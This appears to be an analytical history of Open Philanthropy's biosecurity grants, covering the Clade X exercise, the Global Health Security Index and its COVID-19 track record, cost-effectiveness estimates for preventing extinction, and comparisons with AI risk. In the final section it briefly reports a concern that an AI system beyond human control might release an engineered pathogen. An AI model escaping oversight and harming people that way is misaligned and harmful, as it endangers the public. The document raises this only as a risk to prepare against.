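According to Open Philanthropy, King's laboratory and researchers at the National Institutes of Health later developed a vaccine that outperformed commercial flu vaccines in preclinical trials. Open Philanthropy gave a further $3.2 million for related work. The earlier grant clearly contributed to this vaccine, but many candidates that do well in preclinical trials fail in human trials.

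### What CHS produced

On May 15, 2018, CHS held Clade X, a one-day pandemic exercise in Washington. Open Philanthropy paid for it (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Center for Health Security to host Clade X*, 2017). Ten prominent people from national security and epidemic response played American leaders at a series of National Security Council meetings. In the scenario, a fringe group that wanted to reduce the human population had released an engineered virus. It was only moderately contagious and moderately lethal, but there was no vaccine, and 150 million people died within a year. CHS ended the day with six policy goals (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed*, 2018). One was to be able to produce vaccines and drugs for new pathogens in months rather than years.

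The exercise reached people who could change policy. NTI helped run a version for congressional staff, again with Open Philanthropy's support. *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a later version in which three members of Congress played. But taking part in an exercise does not by itself change a law or a budget, and some of the players already sat on a commission concerned with the subject.

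Open Philanthropy also fully funded a CHS study of which microbes could cause a global catastrophe. For *The Characteristics of Pandemic Pathogens* (2018), Adalja, Watson and colleagues drew on interviews with more than 120 experts. They concluded that the most likely natural threat was an RNA virus that spreads through the respiratory tract, because such viruses mutate quickly and respiratory spread is hard to stop. A virus that people could pass on before they felt ill would be especially dangerous. They criticized governments for planning around lists of known biological weapons and recent outbreaks, and noted that coronaviruses did not get the dedicated surveillance that influenza did.

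The virus that causes COVID-19 appeared less than two years later and fit this description closely. Adalja and colleagues deserve credit for the description, though SARS had already shown that a coronavirus could spread between countries. Even if governments had taken their advice at once, they would have had little time to build a surveillance system or develop new drugs.

At the end of 2020, Tom Inglesby and his deputy, Anita Cicero, used the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *2019 Annual Report* (2020) to thank Open Philanthropy and other funders for making the center's work possible, including its work on COVID-19. A grantee's thanks are weak evidence of impact. But Open Philanthropy had provided a large part of the center's budget for three years, so the center probably entered the pandemic with more staff and more freedom to respond than it would have had otherwise. It is much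 harder to tell how much the center's work changed the response.

### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

Outside researchers have examined the Global Health Security Index in much more detail than other projects Open Philanthropy supported. The index is a public scorecard of countries' readiness for outbreaks, and NTI received $476,859 in February 2017 to plan it with CHS and the Economist Intelligence Unit. The World Health Organization (WHO) already had a similar tool, the Joint External Evaluation, but Open Philanthropy believed that countries could score well on it while being unprepared for a pandemic. It hoped an independent index would embarrass governments into investing more, but was mainly unsure whether the new index would measure preparedness any better.

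The pilot covered four countries. Good Ventures' *Nuclear Threat Initiative* lists a second grant of $3,556,773 in July 2018, which paid for work on a full version. The Gates Foundation and the Robertson Foundation also contributed to the Index. NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* announced the results on October 24, 2019. The average score across 195 countries was 40.2 out of 100.

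COVID-19 soon let researchers test the scores, and the first results were discouraging. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared both tools' scores with deaths per million up to July 2020 and found poor correlations. The two sets of scores correlated strongly with each other, at 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This weakens the hope that the Index would capture much that WHO's evaluation had missed, although the two could still differ considerably on particular countries.

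Later findings were mixed. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role*, reviewed 20 studies, 12 of which looked at mortality. Seven found that countries with higher scores had more deaths, three found fewer, and three found no significant relationship, with one study counted twice because the relationship reversed during the pandemic. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a similar reversal in the United Kingdom and major European Union countries, where higher scores went with higher death rates early on but lower ones by July 2021.

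Poorly prepared countries tend to leave more deaths uncounted and to have younger populations, which makes them look more successful than they were. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for both and held national income constant. With these adjustments, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with a death rate about 10% lower 300 days after a country's first case, but the uncertainty range extended to no difference. The association was stronger at 100 days.

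*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) made similar corrections for 177 countries up to September 2021. It found that neither the Index nor other preparedness measures were meaningfully associated with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. It also found fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and one another. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) instead used excess deaths, the number above what earlier trends predicted, in 59 countries. Countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the relationship was weaker when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately.

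The early finding that prepared countries did worse was therefore probably misleading. But the Index has not reliably predicted which countries would do well, and much of what it measures seems to be wealth and the strengths that come with it. None of these studies tested Open Philanthropy's original hope that a bad score would push a government to spend more on preparedness. A bad score could have had that effect even if the Index predicted deaths poorly.

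### Yassif's move and the later grants

In November 2018 Open Philanthropy gave NTI another $1.9 million for projects to reduce catastrophic biological risks, and NTI hired Yassif as a senior fellow to carry them out. The work included strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. NTI had already received about $9.6 million in two earlier grants that Yassif investigated for Open Philanthropy. According to Open Philanthropy, Zabel investigated the new one, so Yassif did not formally evaluate the grant that would pay for her job.

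Yassif's witness biography for the U.S. Congress says she recommended and managed about $40 million in biosecurity grants and that they "rebuilt the field". The amount is plausible, since the policy grants from August 2016 through the Index total about $35 million, and she also managed some grants that others had started. More than half of the $35 million went to CHS. Whether the grants rebuilt the field is harder to assess. They clearly gave several think tanks more staff time for biosecurity, but a biography is not an independent judgment of what the think tanks achieved with that time.

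Open Philanthropy kept funding the main grantees after Yassif left. In September 2019 it renewed its support for CHS with $19.5 million over three years, later raised to $20,192,755. The renewal also covered the fellowship program, which previously had its own grant. The two earlier grants totaled $18.7 million, so CHS's support grew only slightly. Georgetown received $3.6 million in early 2020. NTI received $8 million over three years for its biosecurity program, and later about $7.8 million more, partly for work to prevent the misuse of made-to-order DNA.

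## How staff compared biological risk with AI, and what critics answered

In the July/August 2017 issue of its journal, *Health Security*, CHS published a working definition of "global catastrophic biological risks" (GCBRs) and ten invited replies. Open Philanthropy was funding CHS's work on the subject. In ContagionLive's *A Global Catastrophic Biologic Risk By Any Other Name* (2017), Tom Inglesby said that many in his profession recognized such risks but had not named them or spent enough time on how they might occur.

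*Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Schoch-Spana, Cicero and colleagues, 2017) defines these risks (GCBRs) as events in which a biological agent could cause a "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and the private sector together could not control. The agent could occur naturally, be released deliberately or escape from a laboratory. If unchecked, such an event would cause great suffering, loss of life and sustained damage to governments, economies, international relations or security.

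The definition sets no minimum death toll, because a disease that widely reduced fertility could be a catastrophe without killing many people. The CHS team applied the definition to past epidemics and found that the Black Death fit best. The 2009 flu pandemic did not qualify, and whether HIV/AIDS did depended on the place and period. The 1918 flu killed 20 to 50 million people and had several of the defining features, but it did no lasting damage to governments or economies.

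In *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, Open Philanthropy's program officer, Yassif (2017), concentrated on pandemics that could kill more than 100 million people, though she also allowed for agents that damage fertility. The 1918 flu killed fewer people than that. In a later work with the same title, Gregory Lewis of the Future of Humanity Institute used a higher threshold of about 10% of humanity, or well over 700 million people.

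In one reply, *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Palmer, Tiu and colleagues questioned whether the category was clear enough to use. They pointed out that some scholars regard epidemics as the only global catastrophes in history, while others say no epidemic has qualified. CHS had not firmly classified its own examples either. Palmer and colleagues also objected to the word "sudden", because several modest successive outbreaks, or a slow decline in a population's health, could do as much harm as one large shock. In *A Global Catastrophic Biological Risk Is Not Just About Biology*, Barbeschi stressed that such a disaster depends on the state of society as well as on the pathogen.

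These critics object to the wording, but none denies that extreme biological risks deserve more work. The choice of contributors may partly explain this. Yassif wrote one of the ten replies, and people at organizations Open Philanthropy funded wrote at least three others, including Palmer's.

CHS heard more doubts when it interviewed a wider group of 44 experts from 11 countries in 2017. In *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases*, Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues (2019) reported that the experts had no shared idea of what a GCBR was. Some thought the term could alienate poorer countries because it usually leaves out the infectious diseases they already live with. The team advised advocates to talk about pandemics instead.

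### What preventing extinction might be worth

The research article *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), in the same issue of *Health Security*, compared the cost of saving a year of life by preventing small biological attacks with the cost of doing so by preventing human extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Open Philanthropy had helped pay for Millett's post.

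They started from a World Bank estimate of the cost of bringing the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum standards. Doing this for a century would cost about $250 billion. They assumed that this spending would reduce deaths from ordinary attacks by 20% but the risk of extinction by only 1%, since anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design a weapon to defeat medical defenses.

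The cost per life-year is C/(N × L × R), where C is the $250 billion, N is the expected number of events in a century, L is the life-years lost in each event and R is the reduction in risk. For extinction, they assumed that humanity would otherwise have had a population of 10 billion for 1.6 million years, so L is roughly 10^16.

History offers some guidance on N for small attacks and none for extinction, so they estimated the extinction risk in three ways:

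- At a 2008 conference in Oxford, participants' median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one.
- An earlier assessment of research on dangerous flu viruses implied a 0.016% to 0.8% chance per year of a resulting pandemic, once they had allowed for misuse and for research outside the United States. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in extinction or something equally final.
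- Among past chemical and biological terrorist attacks, each tenfold increase in deaths made an attack about a third as likely. They extended this pattern to attacks that kill more than 5 billion people, assumed that a tenth of those would lead to extinction, and made a similar calculation for wars.

| Event | Expected number per century | Cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|---|
| Attack killing 1–10 people | 100 | $25–250 million |
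| Attack killing 100–1,000 | 10 | $2.5–25 million |
| Attack killing 10,000–100,000 | 1 | $250,000–2.5 million |
| Extinction, from the survey | 0.0005–0.02 | $0.125–5 |
| Extinction, from flu research | 0.0000016–0.00008 | $31–1,600 |
| Extinction, from past attacks and wars | 0.00005–0.00014 | $18–50 |

With the survey's 2%, for example, the cost is $250 billion divided by 0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01, or about 12 cents. Even the highest figure for extinction, $1,600, is less than a hundredth of the lowest figure for ordinary attacks. The 1% reduction is a guess, but the ranking would stay the same if that guess were ten times too high.

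The result depends far more on counting people who might live hundreds of thousands of years from now. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discounted future costs and benefits by 5% a year, their estimate based on the survey was still $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year, which compares well with health care in rich countries. Their estimates based on flu research ($330,000 to $16 million) and on past attacks and wars ($190,000 to $500,000) were worse than ordinary health spending. They argued that preventing extinction still deserved priority over preventing low-casualty attacks. That holds for the smallest attacks, but the range based on flu research overlaps with the cost of preventing attacks that kill tens of thousands.

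Karnofsky had refused in 2014 to let arguments of this type dominate his decisions. Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves called their estimates rough first guesses and wanted more research before anyone spent large sums. They also thought the two lower estimates might be too low, because historical data cannot reflect future biotechnology.

### Biology against AI

Their paper compared biological risks only with one another, but Zabel (2017) compared them with AI in *Biosecurity as an EA Cause Area*, a talk to effective altruists. She judged biology a smaller threat to the long-term future than AI, though she gave no figures and called Open Philanthropy's thinking preliminary.

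Zabel also thought there was less to gain from biosecurity. AI that turned out well could greatly increase what people can do, whereas the best outcome in biosecurity is that nothing happens. She expected most of the biological risk to come from people who wanted to do harm, while in AI she worried more about well-meaning people and curious researchers. A few laboratories might hold most of the advanced AI capabilities, but millions of people might one day be able to do serious biological damage.

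The spread of actors in biological risk also helps a funder, because researchers can develop a drug or vaccine without the cooperation of whoever might release the pathogen. In AI, the people who could cause a disaster are more often the same people who could prevent it.

Zabel's ranking agrees with later estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* reports that Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from an engineered pandemic and 0.01% from a natural one. His estimates are not very independent of Zabel's ranking, because he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, whose researchers had advised Open Philanthropy for years.

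In her talk *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update (2018)*, Zabel said that biosecurity had far more people and money than AI safety, but she questioned how much of the biosecurity work was relevant to the most extreme events. In 2017, she had said that until recently it was close to taboo in the field to discuss attacks or outbreaks that would kill more than a million people.

### Deliberate attack moves to the top

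In 2014 GiveWell guessed that natural pandemics were the largest current biological danger and that engineered pathogens might overtake them later. By 2017 staff ranked deliberate attacks first, accidents second and natural pandemics last. The rankings differ partly because the 2014 guess covered biological threats in general, while the 2017 ranking covered only those that might derail civilization, which Zabel thought would mean hundreds of millions or billions of deaths.

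Like Berger, she began her case that natural pandemics were the lesser threat by pointing out that humans had survived so far. She added that she knew of only one confirmed case of a disease wiping out a mammal species. She also said that modern medicine can produce vaccines and treatments, and that very deadly diseases may spread less because their victims stay at home or die quickly. Meanwhile, gene editing and cheaper DNA synthesis were giving more people the means to make pathogens worse than natural ones. In its report on vaccines and antivirals, Open Philanthropy (2018) also ranked engineered pathogens as a greater catastrophic danger than natural ones.

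Zabel acknowledged that modern travel and trade might make people more vulnerable than their ancestors were. She also acknowledged that deliberate biological attacks have been very rare, so history gives no more reason to fear terrorists than to fear natural outbreaks.

David Manheim, whose research Open Philanthropy funded in late 2017, made this objection in *Health Security* in 2018. He argued that the risk from natural pandemics is much more uncertain than such rankings assume. The historical record is incomplete and subject to selection bias, and the risk changes over time, so the rarity of past catastrophes is weak evidence of the present rate.

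Manheim's argument does not show that natural pandemics are the greater danger. If Ord's figures are roughly right, the natural risk could be a hundred times higher than he thought and still be smaller than the engineered risk. But the 3% estimate for engineered pandemics is also a judgment, with no past cases behind it, so the ranking rests mostly on expectations about what biotechnology will let people do. Open Philanthropy later invited outside researchers to help estimate the risk of biological catastrophe, partly by collecting historical data. It also wanted them to list changes that would make past rates a poor guide, such as a collapse of the taboo on biological weapons.

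### The cost of secrecy

Staff could not fully defend the ranking in public because of information hazards, the same concern that had shortened the 2018 report.

Zabel combined this concern with Nick Bostrom's idea of the "unilateralist's curse", that when many well-meaning people can each publish something dangerous, the least cautious of them determines whether it gets published. In an example from her own work, she wanted to show a document to someone she considered a potential ally. She thought the danger was minimal, but an adviser disagreed, so she didn't share it.

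Zabel acknowledged that this caution made recruitment harder and gave people who wanted to enter the field less information for choosing what to work on. Staff also spent a great deal of time deciding what they could say. A new scheme to fund graduate study and internships had accepted six people by the time of her talk, but Open Philanthropy did not know how much a lack of money was holding people back. Zabel feared that its grants would look like an endorsement of career paths that staff did not yet understand.

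It was also harder for outsiders to scrutinize the reasoning. People who doubt that terrorists could cause a global catastrophe need to see the argument for that claim, which was the part staff were least willing to publish.

### What the grant totals show

If staff thought AI was the greater danger, one might expect them to have given it more money. The individual grants and Karnofsky's annual reviews give approximate funding totals by date of award.

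| Year | Biosecurity | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $0.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2016 | $5.2 million | about $11 million |
| 2017 | about $38 million | more than $30 million |

Three grants account for most of the 2017 figures. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, received $30 million over three years. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security received $16 million, which its *2017 Annual Report* describes as Open Philanthropy's largest biosecurity grant up to then. The University of Washington's flu vaccine project received $11.4 million.

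By this count, AI received about twice as much as biosecurity in 2016. But Karnofsky included the CHS grant in his 2016 total, which put biosecurity ahead that year, $21 million to $11 million, and reduces its 2017 total to about $22 million, behind AI. Over all three years, biosecurity received about $44 million and AI at least $42 million, which is too close to show a preference. The amount of senior staff time spent on AI in 2016 more clearly reflects staff's higher estimate of its danger.

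### Lentzos's criticism

The sums were small by government standards but large for independent biosecurity research. In 2019 Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, argued that Open Philanthropy's money was drawing much of the field's experienced research staff into work on global catastrophes, which are among the least likely biological events. She warned that this could permanently change how people in the field thought and what policies they proposed. A private funder had become powerful in international biosecurity policy before scholars had examined its influence, and unlike governments, it was not even nominally accountable to voters.

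Lentzos had already disputed the idea that terrorists could kill tens of millions. In *Ignore Bill Gates* (Lentzos 2017), she argued that terrorists prefer weapons with a proven record, that few had considered biological ones, and that making an effective weapon takes more skill than people assume. She thought the real danger came from states and groups they sponsor, and she wanted governments to modernize the Biological Weapons Convention.

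On this last point, her view was close to that of the people she criticized. Zabel listed states among the possible attackers, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie noted that the convention's support staff was three people with less than $1 million a year. After moving to NTI, Yassif worked on the same problem. In *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2023), Yassif, Korol and Kane considered how to keep states from wanting biological weapons.

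Open Philanthropy's defenders replied that a very unlikely event can still deserve attention if it would do enough harm. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had worked out an example. The argument is sound, but applying it requires some idea of how unlikely the event is, which Lentzos and Open Philanthropy disagreed about.

Defenders also said that extreme risks were neglected because future generations cannot vote and governments rarely plan beyond the next election. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, published by 80,000 Hours, gives this some support. It reports that American biodefense spending rose from about $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026, but that work aimed at the worst pandemics remained especially neglected. 80,000 Hours is a career-advice nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has funded, so it is not a neutral source.

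Another reply was that every funder steers research, as the government had done with its contracts at CHS. But government money comes from several agencies with different aims, whereas CHS was now likely to depend mainly on one donor. Government agencies are also more accountable, since a legislature can at least question them about their priorities.

Zabel had heard a different worry from skeptics in the field, that speculative risks would draw money away from people who are suffering now. She called this worry "very reasonable", but said many biosecurity experts had still become interested in GCBRs. It is hard to know how many would have done so without the grants.

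### The two programs in 2025 and 2026

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who co-wrote the 2017 estimate, now runs the biosecurity program. He too considers AI the more important problem. The program has still grown, to more than 140 grants totaling over $260 million, according to Longterm Wiki.

The program emphasizes physical defenses more than it did in 2017, when most of its money went to policy institutes. It supports better respiratory protection and the genetic sequencing of samples, including wastewater, to detect an unfamiliar pathogen early. In August 2025 Snyder-Beattie described these as ways to keep people alive in the worst cases, with death rates near 100%, until researchers can develop a treatment. People can also use masks without knowing in advance which pathogen they must stop.

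The program now also plans for biological dangers that AI could create. Snyder-Beattie worries that AI could make it easier for terrorists to release an engineered pathogen, or that an AI system beyond human control might release one itself. His other concerns include a state weapons program that goes wrong.

If AI can supply expertise that an attacker lacks, the number of capable attackers depends partly on what a few companies let their models do. This weakens the contrast Zabel drew in 2017 between a few AI laboratories and millions of potential biological attackers. It also weakens Lentzos's argument that terrorists lack the skill to make biological weapons, but not her argument that few of them want such weapons. Even a funder who ranks AI first has reason to pay for biological defenses, because a mask works equally well whether a person or an AI system designed the pathogen.
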